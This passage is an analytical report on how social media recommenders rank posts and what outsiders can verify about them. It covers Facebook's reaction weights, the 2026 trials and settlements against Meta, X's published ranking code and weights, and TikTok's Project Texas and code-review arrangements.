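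Some of the multipliers were far larger than 30. Until January 2021, Facebook weighted posts with live video up to 600 times as heavily as other posts, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents. After the attack on the US Capitol that month, the company capped the multiplier at 60. The score had no upper limit, so a penalty meant to demote a post had little effect on posts with extremely high scores. A post with 10,000 points still ranks above a post with 900 after a penalty halves its score. An assessor who checked only that the code applied the penalty correctly would have found no fault, even though some of the most widely promoted posts would have stayed near the top.

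### The angry reaction

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported from the documents that an emoji reaction had counted as much as five likes since 2017, before MSI. Facebook reasoned that posts with many reactions kept people more engaged. A "love" and an "angry" counted the same. In a weighted sum, a 2% chance of an angry reaction therefore added as much to a post's score as a 10% chance of a like.

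One employee warned early on that the change could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", as quoted in The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. The same person thought it might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied, "It's possible", according to a Washington Post excerpt in Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a ‘Like’*. The two employees guessed the direction of the effect correctly but had no way to calculate its size.

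A later internal study, from November 2019, found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" reactions seemed more frequent on low-quality civic news, civic and health misinformation, and anti-vaccine posts than on other civic and health content. The study is quoted in a press report that Canal Meio reposted. According to Nieman Lab (2021), a separate 2019 report on MSI as a whole found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many pages, with Fox News attracting the most.

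The November study found a correlation, which is not enough to show that the weight spread the misinformation, because people may get angry at false posts wherever those posts rank. Facebook's changes to the weight provide stronger evidence. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that reducing the weight of the angry reaction limited the spread of such content, and that surveys showed users didn't like seeing angry reactions on their posts. The company eventually cut the weight to zero. *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blogger's note on the Post's story, claims that this had no effect on engagement.

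Part of the trouble was that nobody had settled what an angry reaction meant. When a user asked for a "dislike" button, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, publicly pointed to the angry reaction as a substitute. Yet the formula counted each angry reaction in favor of showing the post to more people. If some users meant "I don't want this", the weight had the wrong sign for them, and a larger weight made the error worse. Even if the ranking network had predicted angry reactions perfectly, this error would have remained, because it was in the weight, which people had set by hand.

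### What Meta's system cards leave out

Meta now publishes pages called system cards, each explaining one AI system on Facebook or Instagram to ordinary users. One of them is the page that describes Explore's models and signals as changing frequently. Each card outlines how the system gathers and orders posts, gives examples of the signals it uses and the predictions it makes, and lists the settings users can change.

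The cards don't give the weights. A reader can learn from them that the chance of a comment affects the order of a feed, but not whether a comment counts for more or less than three likes, which determines the order in the example above. They also omit what happened when the company changed a weight, how often the predictions are wrong for teenagers, and how much of a typical feed concerns any given subject. The cards are useful as an introduction, but they contain no claim precise enough for an assessor to test.

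Publishing the weights would fix only part of this. The 2021 leak ended the secrecy around Facebook's point values for a time, but no one could have learned from those values alone that angry reactions clustered on health misinformation. Facebook learned that from internal studies, and an assessor would need those studies, or the data to repeat them, more than the point values.

### Los Angeles: a verdict about design

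*K.G.M. v. Meta* was the first of the 2026 trials over harm to young users to end in a verdict against both Meta and Google. The plaintiff, Kaley, who was 20 at the time of the trial, said that using YouTube and Instagram from a young age had led to compulsive use and contributed to depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap, which makes Snapchat, settled before the trial began.

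In American law, Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers attacked the design of the services. Thubron's *Jury reaches verdict in social media addiction trial* explains that Judge Carolyn Kuhl had ruled that Section 230 does not automatically bar such claims. She left jurors to decide whether features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendation algorithms had caused harm.

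Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified. On 25 March, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, a majority of jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing and operating their platforms. They also found that the companies knew of possible harm to minors and failed to warn users adequately. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and put 70% of the responsibility on Meta and 30% on YouTube, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*.

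Both companies said they would appeal. Meta argued that teenage mental health is too complex to link to a single app. Google said the case misunderstood YouTube, which it called a streaming platform, not a social media site (KIOS, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). At trial, the defence had also pointed to turmoil in Kaley's family.

The jury divided responsibility 70/30 between two companies but didn't divide it among infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and ranking, so engineers can't learn from the verdict which of these to change or by how much. The verdict is also narrower in scope than a certificate would be, because the jurors had to decide whether careless design harmed one person. A single case can refute a claim that a design is safe for all its users much more easily than it can support one.

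At the trial, an internal Meta document showed that only 1.1% of teenage users had turned on the existing daily time limit, according to The Indian Express' *Meta agrees to $17bn child safety settlement*. An assessor who confirmed that the limit existed and worked would therefore have learned almost nothing about how long teenagers spent in the app.

### New Mexico: a harmful purpose and an untouched formula

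In the first part of New Mexico's two-part case against Meta, a jury heard claims that the company had misled the public about the safety of its platforms for children. The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million, PPC Land reports. In recorded video testimony, Zuckerberg rejected the word "addictive", saying, "That's not what we're trying to do with the products", according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*.

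In the second part, held in May without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid considered whether the platforms were a public nuisance and what Meta should do about it. Public nuisance is a legal category that covers harms to the community, such as pollution. On 11 May, a computer science expert testified that the court should order Meta to change the formula that recommends content to minors so that safety counts as much as engagement, according to the legal news service Law360 (Salvatore, 2026).

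A request to count safety as much as engagement does not settle which weights the formula should use, because equal weights do not guarantee equal influence on the order of posts. Suppose a second model predicts the chance that a post will do a teenager no harm, and the system adds this safety score to the engagement score with equal weight. Post C has an engagement score of 0.50 and a safety score of 0.97, for a total of 1.47. Post D has scores of 0.30 and 0.99, for a total of 1.29. C ranks first, just as it would without the safety score. The safety scores differ by only 0.02, while the engagement scores differ by 0.20, so D ranks first only if safety has more than ten times the weight of engagement.

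Under another reading, a court could leave the formula alone but forbid Meta to launch any new version that raises engagement while worsening some measure of safety. This would fit how companies already test changes. Either order would need a definition of safety, and a score for single posts would miss rabbit holes, where the harm comes from a series of posts.

On 6 August Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance because their "purpose and effect is to optimize engagement" even when this harms teenagers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026). He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the damage, bringing the total for both parts to $942 million.

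Biedscheid did not order the change the expert had asked for. The judgment grants no relief on "the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms", as the blog post *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (rawveg, 2026), which quotes it at length, points out. He cited Section 230 and the First Amendment, which protects free speech, as reasons he could not order changes to the algorithm, according to Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). Tech Policy Press reports that he wrote that changes to infinite scroll and autoplay would have to come from lawmakers or the executive, partly because an order against Meta alone could unreasonably harm its position against competitors.

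The court held Meta responsible for optimising engagement but left the optimisation in place. This seems inconsistent, since Biedscheid had rejected Section 230 as a defence on the ground that the state's claim targeted platform design and not what users post. The two positions can be reconciled, though awkwardly, because a court can make a company pay for the consequences of a design without dictating a new one, and an order to change a ranking formula directly alters which speech people see.

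The measures he did order are easier to check. They include a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, restrictions on notifications, weekly warning screens, and a ban on sexualised conversations between minors and Meta's chatbots. The decree lasts five years and applies only in New Mexico. Education Week's *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards* (2026) reports that Meta has no deadline for introducing the measures and has said it will appeal. At trial, Meta argued that it had not interfered with any public right comparable to clean air or water, and that the state's young people also use other platforms (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, 2026).

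In October, in a separate New Mexico case, another judge ordered Meta to pay a much larger sum, $25 billion, for misleading Facebook users. A jury had found 43 million violations involving false or misleading statements about data privacy and about efforts against misinformation and hate speech. Meta plans to appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026). The case was about what Meta told the public, so its outcome doesn't show whether the company's recommender is safe.

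### Design and the model's internals

A ranking system's "purpose and effect", in Biedscheid's phrase, can be tested without examining the inside of its neural network. Its purpose shows in the goals that the company sets for its teams, the actions it trains the model to predict and the weights it attaches to those actions. Internal documents and witnesses can establish all of these. Evidence about the system's effect comes from studies of its users. The Los Angeles jury likewise considered what the companies had built, what they knew and whether they had warned anyone.

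The reported findings in Los Angeles and New Mexico do not settle claims about the model's internals, such as a claim that Instagram's ranking network has learned to detect lonely teenagers and treats them differently from other users. Training might have produced such a pattern from the logs even if no engineer intended it and no document mentions it. A service could also harm lonely teenagers through notifications or endless scrolling without its ranking network having learned this pattern.

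The language of the trials can blur the difference. Mark Lanier, Kaley's lawyer, called YouTube and Instagram "digital casinos", and reports on the New Mexico ruling refer to "addictive algorithms". Both phrases suggest that someone has examined the algorithm and identified the addictive part. But the casino comparison is about design and psychology, specifically unpredictable rewards and how people respond to them. A very simple formula, such as showing the most-liked posts first in an endless feed, could have the same fault.

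### Tennessee: what insiders said about the goal

Tennessee's trial, which opened in Nashville on 27 July, examined in more detail how Instagram measures success. The state, which accused Meta of concealing harm to young people's mental health, showed jurors a 2017 document in which Meta product managers wrote that features such as notifications and infinite scroll "are inherently at odds with well-being". Reuters' *Meta disregarded its own research on teen harm, Tennessee tells jury* reports that Kevin Huff, a lawyer for Meta, answered that such documents prove the company looks for problems so that it can fix them.

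Instagram's top data scientist testified that the company aims to increase the number of "sessions" by teenagers, not the time they spend in the app. He admitted that this time had also been rising, according to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*.

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, moreish content prolongs visits but doesn't cause them, so frequent visits are somewhat better evidence of value than long ones. But a notification can also prompt a visit, and so can a habit the person would like to break. The number of sessions and the total time spent can also rise together. A teenager who goes from four 15-minute sessions a day to ten 8-minute sessions has met the company's goal and now spends 80 minutes a day in the app instead of 60.

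On 20 August the executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm opened Meta's defence. *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits* (Salvatore, 2026) reports the executive's testimony that Meta's efforts to protect children also protect its profits. This can be true in particular cases, and may be true of the angry reaction, if removing its weight did not reduce engagement on Facebook. But it is a weak general assurance. If safety reliably increased profits, companies' ordinary tests of revenue and engagement would be enough to catch dangerous changes. Those tests could miss the harm to a teenager who develops an eating disorder over a year, because the teenager may look like a loyal user for most of that time.

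A Meta safety executive had been more cautious, telling the jury that she could not "rule out" that Instagram causes addiction but believed there was so far no evidence of anything beyond "problematic use", according to Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*. Her answer may be a fair summary of what she knew, but it did not provide the evidence a safety certificate would need to rule out harm above some stated level.

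The most concrete testimony about engineering concerned code outside the model. The designer who released infinite scroll in 2006 said that adding a time delay to help users stop scrolling had taken him fewer than ten lines of code, according to Law360's *Instagram Could Easily Disrupt User Permascrolling, Jury Told*. An engineer can describe exactly what those lines do and an assessor can confirm that they run, although his experiment doesn't show that such a delay would help teenagers on Instagram.

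Hall (2026) reported in *Internal Meta documents were at the center* that Tennessee settled with Meta in late August, before the trial's planned seven weeks were over.

### The settlement with the states

Another trial, brought by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, had opened in federal court in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Mosseri began testifying there on 25 August and defended Meta's record on child safety, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The next day Meta announced a settlement with most of the country's attorneys general. It will pay about $12 billion over ten years, and roughly $5 billion more if its competitors accept similar obligations. It admitted no wrongdoing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers has approved the agreement, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform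 Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026). Lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram unless a parent changes the setting, and block most use between midnight and 6 a.m. The default limit drops to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap join, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers by default and let them choose a chronological, non-personalised feed. Teenagers who choose that feed avoid the personalised ranker, but the option sets no standard for how the ranker must behave for those who keep it. Since 1.1% of teenagers used the old time limit, few may switch to the chronological feed unless their parents require it, which the settlement allows.

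An assessor can test the settlement's two-hour and midnight requirements with a clock, provided that Meta knows which users are under 18. The company has a year to build a system that distinguishes children under 13, teenagers and adults with specified levels of accuracy. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out that the settlement doesn't address infinite scroll. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader who testified in Oakland, warned parents and officials not to treat the settlement as an "all clear".

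Under the settlement, Meta and a committee of the states will also jointly choose an independent auditor. The auditor will have access to staff, systems, raw data and internal documents, and will assess whether Meta has introduced the measures and whether they work. This is far more access than outsiders get from Haugen's documents or the system cards. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen, a co-founder of the non-profit Integrity Institute, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data.

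## X and TikTok: what reading the source code can establish

Facebook's point values became public because an employee copied internal documents, whereas X, formerly Twitter, published its own. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and released much of the code behind its main feed in March 2023. In January 2026 X released the code of a new system, and it has since added to that release. TikTok offered to let the American software company Oracle read its code privately, to reassure the US government.

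The source code for a ranking network is the text that programmers write. It specifies what information the network takes in, what arithmetic it performs and what kinds of predictions it produces. The trained parameters, the numbers that determine which posts get high predictions, are in separate files produced by training, so someone can read every line of the code without seeing any of them.

### Twitter's release of 2023

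The release covered the For You feed, which mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from other accounts. According to Twitter, the system ran about 5 billion times a day. Each run took 220 seconds of processor time, but the work was spread over many machines, so the user waited less than 1.5 seconds on average.

Each run began by collecting about 1,500 candidate posts. One component, RealGraph, estimated how likely two users were to interact. Another, SimClusters, sorted users into communities with shared interests. The heavy ranker, a neural network with about 48 million parameters, then scored the candidates. According to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, the system had hundreds of hand-engineered features. These are quantities that engineers expect to be useful and write code to compute, such as how often the user has liked an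 author's earlier posts.

The heavy ranker predicted ten things a user might do with a post, and notes in the repository gave a weight for each:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Watch at least half of the video | 0.005 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Open the conversation and stay at least two minutes | 10 |
| Open the conversation and like or reply there | 11 |
| Open the author's profile and like or reply there | 12 |
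| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply, and the author engages with the reply | 75 |
| Ask to see less of this, block or mute | −74 |
| Report | −369 |

According to the notes, the weights vary widely because the team first chose them to make each prediction contribute about equally to the average score, which gives rare actions large weights. The team then adjusted the weights to improve the company's metrics.

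Published figures for Twitter's weights should include a date and a unit. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, repeats a reading in which a reply is worth 27 retweets. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, by ernests, gives a reply a weight of 13.5, or 27 times the weight of a like. Twitter may have changed the weight between the two readings, or somebody may have confused likes with retweets.

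With the table, anyone who knew the ten predicted probabilities for a post could calculate its basic score. But nobody outside Twitter had the probabilities, because they came from the trained network. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observes that the code doesn't directly specify how to rank tweets, since models learn this from records of past engagement. Twitter released neither those models nor the data. Social Media Today reported that Twitter also left out code that it thought would compromise users' safety and privacy or its defences against bad actors. According to *The algorithm*, Twitter's introduction to the main repository, most of the published components had build files, but there was no top-level build file to assemble them into a working system.

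Readers of the code found that it multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by four for people who followed them and by two for people who did not. Twitter had promised subscribers an advantage, but the public had not known its size. Readers also found labels that marked whether an author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to track metrics, and soon deleted them. The labels alone didn't show that the ranker favoured anyone, and deleting them could not stop it from learning to favour particular authors from engagement data.

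### The Grok-based system of 2026

X has updated its recommendation code, though less regularly than Musk promised. On 10 January 2026 he said he would publish the new algorithm within seven days and release updates every month with notes for developers, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The next update in the repository's notes is dated 15 May, and a much larger one followed on 13 August. The company's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, showed a further change on 10 September, under the name SpaceXAI.

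The May 2026 edition of *X For You Feed Algorithm*, from Musk's AI company xAI, explains how the system works. A component called Thunder fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another called Phoenix looks for posts from other accounts. One Phoenix network turns the user's history into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and another does the same for each post. Phoenix then retrieves the posts whose embeddings best match the user's.

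Phoenix then ranks all the candidates with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. X adapted this transformer from the published code of Grok-1. It takes in the user's history of likes, replies and other actions along with the candidate posts, and predicts the probability of each possible response to each post. Its inputs include embeddings that the system looks up with several hash functions, much as Pinterest's does. The system combines the predictions in a weighted sum and adjusts the result with further rules.

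In X's code, the network's score for a post does not depend on the other posts in the batch. The network is a transformer, in which each part of the input can normally draw on every other part through a mechanism called attention. X's code blocks attention between candidate posts, so each one can draw on the user's history but not on the other candidates. Because this holds for any parameter values, reading the code is enough to establish it, provided that X runs the code it published.

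According to the README, X has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system". Engineers may welcome having fewer parts to maintain, but the change removes much of what outside readers could learn from the 2023 code. If a line of code computed how often a user had liked an author's posts, a reader could tell that somebody thought this mattered. The new system receives the user's whole history and learns what matters, so that information is now in the model's parameters instead of the code.

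The releases differ in how much else they include:

| Release | Hand-set ranking weights | Trained parameters of the main ranker |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Published | Withheld |
| January 2026 | Withheld | Withheld |
| May 2026 | Withheld | Small demonstration model only |
| August 2026 | Published | Small demonstration model only |

The January release shows that a block counts against a post and a reply counts for it, but not by how much, as heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* pointed out. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers said the release would not help people who want to understand how X works now.

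The demonstration model released in May fills part of the gap. It represents each item with 256 numbers, has two transformer layers and comes as a file of about 3 gigabytes. Outsiders can run it from retrieval to ranking, which they couldn't do with the 2023 release. The production model has more layers and wider embeddings, according to documentation quoted by Onyx Digital Intelligence (2026). Tests on the small model can expose faults in code that both models use, but they can't establish which posts the production model ranks higher, because models of different sizes may learn different things even from the same logs.

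### How the same code can reverse a ranking

A ranker with two features is enough to show what goes missing. Suppose a company publishes this code in full:

```
def score(post, theta):
    return (theta[0]
            + theta[1] * post.on_followed_topic
            + theta[2] * post.contains_quarrel)
```

Each feature is 1 or 0, and the array `theta` holds three parameters that the system learns from its logs. Post A is on a topic the user follows and contains no quarrel, while post B is off-topic and contains one. A's score is $\theta_0 + \theta_1$ and B's is $\theta_0 + \theta_2$, so A ranks first exactly when $\theta_1 > \theta_2$, which nobody can determine from the code.

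Let the company train the ranker to predict replies with logistic regression, the method that YouTube adapted for viewing time. In the first month, users reply to 2% of ordinary posts, 6% of posts on followed topics and 4% of quarrels. If no post in the logs has both features, training fits the three rates exactly, and each parameter is the logarithm of a ratio of odds:

$$\theta_1 = \ln\frac{0.06/0.94}{0.02/0.98} \approx 1.14, \qquad \theta_2 = \ln\frac{0.04/0.96}{0.02/0.98} \approx 0.71$$

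A ranks first. The next month a bitter election begins, and users reply to 9% of quarrels while the other rates do not change. Retraining raises $\theta_2$ to about 1.58, so B ranks first. The feed now favours quarrels over the user's interests, but the public repository would show no change.

If an engineer had typed 1.14 and 0.71 into the code by hand, someone would have had to edit the second number to get the same reversal, and the edit would have left a dated record, probably with a reason. Facebook's weight on angry reactions was set by hand, so employees could argue about it and eventually set it to zero.

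Publishing the three parameters would fix the problem in the toy example, because the features have names. Publishing the production model's parameters would help less at X, because none is labelled as the one for quarrels. It would still be a large gain, since outsiders could give the model any history they liked and see how it ranks a set of posts.

*Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that a bias towards right-wing extremist content and conspiracy theories is now in X's trained model rather than its source code. Angry posts draw quick reactions, so a model that learns from reactions will promote them without instructions from Musk. The toy ranker shows that this mechanism can work, but not that X's model has the bias. The published code can't settle whether it does. That requires tests on the live feed, which several research teams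 have run.

### What the August weights add

The August release restored the hand-set weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the code by someone who read it with the help of AI, finds that Phoenix makes about sixty predictions for each post. A like again has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20 and a report −234. Predicted viewing time has a weight of 0.004 per second. The trade publication Social Media Today reported the same figures for likes, replies and copied links, describing them as points "per action".

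The weights multiply the model's predicted probabilities for one particular viewer, not counts of likes or reports that have already happened. The claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which spread after the report weight of 234 was divided by the like weight of 0.5, is therefore mistaken. A comment in X's code explains this distinction and adds that rare actions need larger weights to have any influence.

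Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that a viewer likes a post, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report. These contribute 0.05, 0.10 and −0.0234 to the post's score. If the predicted chance of a report rises to 1%, it contributes −2.34, which is more than a certain like could offset. The weight of −234 multiplies the predicted chance of a report, so an actual report does not subtract 234 from the score. It may still affect the post's reach, for instance through later training or moderation.

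After the sum, the system applies rules that people wrote, and here a reader can predict a good deal. Each further post by the same author gets a smaller share of its score: 100%, then 62.5%, 43.75% and about 34%, with a floor of 25%. For the post in position $k$, counting from zero, these figures fit

$$m_k = 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5^k$$

The code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the account that posted it, so the third post by such an account keeps 0.4375 × 0.75, or about 33%, of its original score. The code also applies the 0.75 multiplier to replies and reposts by accounts the user does follow.

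Another rule favours conversations between people who follow each other. For their original posts, the weight on a reply is 20 instead of 5. At a predicted reply chance of 2%, this raises the reply's contribution to the score from 0.10 to 0.40. The chance of a like would have to rise by 60 percentage points to add as much. Somebody at X chose that bonus, and outsiders could at most have guessed at it before August. A separate rule can lift one post by a small account to around the fifteenth position, to give it a chance of being seen.

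X's code still contains plenty of hand-written policy, which does not fit well with the README's claim that X has removed most heuristics. The claim is strongest for judging what is relevant to a user, which X has handed to the model. Disclosure works well for the hand-written policy, because a creator can learn from the code why eight posts in a morning compete with one another, and an assessor can check whether it applies the 0.75 correctly. Neither can work out whether a given post will reach a given person, because the probabilities that go into the sum come from the unpublished model.

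### Special treatment and withheld parts

The most useful finding from August may be about exemptions. *Excluded to reduce gameability* (Clayton Bax, Onyx Digital Intelligence, 2026) traces how X handles coordinated reply spam. A language model flags replies that look like spam, and ordinary code then confirms or rejects each one. A confirmed reply gets a ranking score of zero and a label that can limit its visibility.

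The spam check skips replies in threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. It also skips replies from accounts that have a high internal reputation score or a grey badge, which X gives to governments and international organisations. These exemptions are policy decisions, as Bax points out, and X's announcement of the release didn't mention them. X may have good reasons for them, since spam under a small account reaches few people and wrongly flagging a ministry could do real harm. The source code shows the exact follower threshold, which would have taken a long time to work out by watching the feed from outside.

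X removed the language model's instructions for identifying spam from the public code "to reduce gameability", so a reader can see who is exempt from the check but not what it looks for. The anonymous guide *What's missing* (2026) lists other gaps, including the production model's parameters, the advertising auction, how X assembles a user's action history, and several severity cutoffs that the public code replaces with the dummy value 9.99.

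X did not release the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said at the release that anyone could now run the systems that filter out rule-breaking posts, which was at best partly true (ETV Bharat, *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker*, 2026). The public code shows what happens to a post once it has a label, but the label may come from a system that outsiders can't run. A new page in the app lets a randomly selected group of users see the labels on their own accounts and posts, which helps with individual complaints.

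X withholds the instructions because spammers would read them too. That is a serious reason not to publish them, but it doesn't rule out inspection by an assessor who is bound to secrecy.

### Whether X runs the code it publishes

Everything so far assumes that the public code matches the system on X's servers. X gave outside researchers early access to the August release, and they trained and ran Phoenix themselves. This is good evidence that the code works, but not that X's servers run the same code. A model the researchers trained would also have different parameters from X's own.

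In July, Musk had promised to publish X's entire code base after a security review and to invite third parties to check that the running system matched it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). When Bax read the August code, he noted that nobody outside X could yet verify that it did.

The reviewers could in principle check whether the published system is the one running on the servers. They would build the programs from the public code, compute a digital fingerprint of each and compare it with that of the program on the servers. They would have to do the same for the configuration files, because someone can change a weight there without changing the program, and for the parameters, whose fingerprint changes after every round of training. Matching fingerprints would prove that the published system is the one in use, but the reviewers would still have to find out how it behaves.

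### Project Texas

TikTok's plan dealt with the matching problem more directly. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese, and American officials feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they watch. In August 2022 TikTok sent a draft agreement of about 90 pages to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investment for security risks.

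Under this plan, called Project Texas, Oracle would store American users' data and a separate American subsidiary would control access to it. Oracle would also inspect the source code and build the app from the code it had inspected, so that nobody could show the inspectors one program and run another. If TikTok broke certain terms, the government could make it suspend the service in the United States. TikTok said it had already spent more than $2 billion on the project.

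The government did not accept the plan. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app's American business, and TikTok sued. In the litigation, the Justice Department said the source code was 2 billion lines long and cited an estimate by Oracle that a review would take three years. Reviewers would have to get through about 1.8 million lines every day while TikTok's engineers kept changing the code.

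The three-year figure is not a decisive objection, because reviewers don't need to give every line the same attention. They can search automatically for code that sends data abroad and concentrate on the parts that choose videos. The government's other objections are harder to answer. ByteDance would continue to develop the recommendation engine in China, and officials didn't trust the company to comply and doubted that they could detect violations. They argued that even a complete review would leave ways for China to exploit the platform.

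TikTok answered that code review was only one of several protections, along with the data controls, outside monitors and the power to suspend the app. It complained that the government had stopped negotiating substantively after receiving the draft and had never explained why those protections were inadequate. It also called the fear of manipulation speculative. The government acknowledged having no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States.

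In December 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the law. The judges largely deferred to officials' national security judgement about Project Texas. On 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law too, relying only on the risk to Americans' data. It did not decide whether the fear of manipulated recommendations would have been enough to justify the law. Neither ruling is therefore a technical finding on whether Oracle could have detected a biased recommender.

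The two-feature ranker suggests why detection would have been difficult. Somebody who wanted TikTok to show fewer videos about a political subject could remove some of the positive reactions to those videos from the training logs. The network would then learn to predict little interest in them. An inspector who read only the code would find an ordinary program that trains on whatever data it gets. The inspector would need the logs, the trained model or tests of the feed to catch the change.

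TikTok's staff had a tool known as "heating" for manually pushing selected videos to a chosen number of views. A code review could reveal that the tool existed and who could use it, but only the tool's records would show which videos the staff promoted.

### The American joint venture

TikTok was unavailable in the United States for some hours in January 2025, and President Trump then repeatedly delayed enforcement of the law. On 22 January 2026 a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, became responsible for American users' data, the recommendation algorithm and content moderation in the country. Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each own 15% of it, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%.

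The venture committed to retraining, testing and updating the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, and to keeping it in Oracle's American cloud. Oracle also helps the venture review the source code continually. This plan goes further than one based mainly on inspecting code, because a learned bias would be in the model's parameters, which retraining changes even if the code stays the same. According to press accounts, the venture licenses the algorithm from ByteDance.

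Retraining may leave patterns from the old model in place if the engineers start from ByteDance's parameters and adjust them with new data. Starting from random numbers avoids carrying those patterns over directly, but the American logs still record reactions only to videos that the old model selected, so training on them could reproduce an old bias. The engineers would need to show some users a more random selection of videos to learn what the old model had left out.

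Retraining could also introduce a new bias, since the venture's engineers now choose the data. To detect either kind of bias by testing, an assessor would have to compare the old and new models, for instance by measuring how often each shows videos on a given subject to similar users. Somebody would also have to decide how large a difference is acceptable. Oracle is poorly placed to decide that alone, because it now owns part of the system it helps to inspect.

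## Sparse autoencoders: attempts to read a recommender's internal representations

A recommender's learned biases are in its parameters, so nobody can find them by reading its code. Engineers can examine the trained model instead. Older methods for doing this explain a single recommendation. A newer one, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites the model's internal numbers as a limited set of active features, which people then try to name.

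### Older ways to explain a recommendation

Feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs to show which counted most. ("Feature" here means an input, such as a video's length.) If a ranker just adds up a few terms, each input's share is its own term. In a deep network, the effect of one input depends on the others, so the shares depend partly on the convention used to divide the score.

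Perturbation instead measures how the score changes when an engineer removes an input and runs the model again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ranker gives a space film a score of 0.60 for someone who has watched *Alien* and *Star Trek*. Removing either film from the history lowers the score to 0.57, so neither seems to matter much. Removing both lowers it to 0.20. The single removals were accurate, but they didn't show that either film alone is enough to keep the score high. An engineer looking for such effects in a history of fifty items would have 1,225 pairs to test and about a quadrillion combinations in all.

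Attention weights, which a transformer such as X's ranker computes internally, show how heavily the network draws on each item in the user's history. They don't show what the later layers do with that information, so an item with a large weight may have lowered the score.

A message such as "Because you watched *Alien*" links a recommendation to a past choice that the user will recognise. A service could pick *Alien* for its similarity to the recommended item after the ranker has finished, and the message would look right even if the ranker had relied on something else. Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Knots to Knobs* that most existing methods produce such after-the-fact justifications and do not inspect the model's internal mechanics.

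An assessor often needs to know about the whole model, for instance whether it treats a group of users differently. Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, point out that attribution, perturbation and attention methods give insight into individual predictions but usually don't show how the embeddings are organised.

### A faithful explanation that a listener can't use

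An explanation can describe a model accurately and still be useless to the person who asked for it. In *Black box algorithms and the rights of individuals*, Gryz and Rojszczak (2021) give the example of a song recommender they helped design for KKBOX, an Asian music-streaming service. The training data held about 7 million user-song pairs. The designers computed extra quantities from this data, such as the number of listening sessions per user and of songs per session, which increased the number of inputs about tenfold, to 185. Some of these derived inputs turned out to be extremely important, so a true explanation would have to cite quantities that were not in the original data and that listeners are unlikely to have thought about.

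The final prediction was a weighted average of five algorithms' predictions, and the model contained more than 1,000 decision trees, each at least 16 levels deep. Fully explaining one song's score would mean tracing the song through some 16,000 branchings. People who ask "why this song?" usually mean "why this song and not that one?", so an engineer would also have to trace the other song in the same way and find a way to compare the two explanations.

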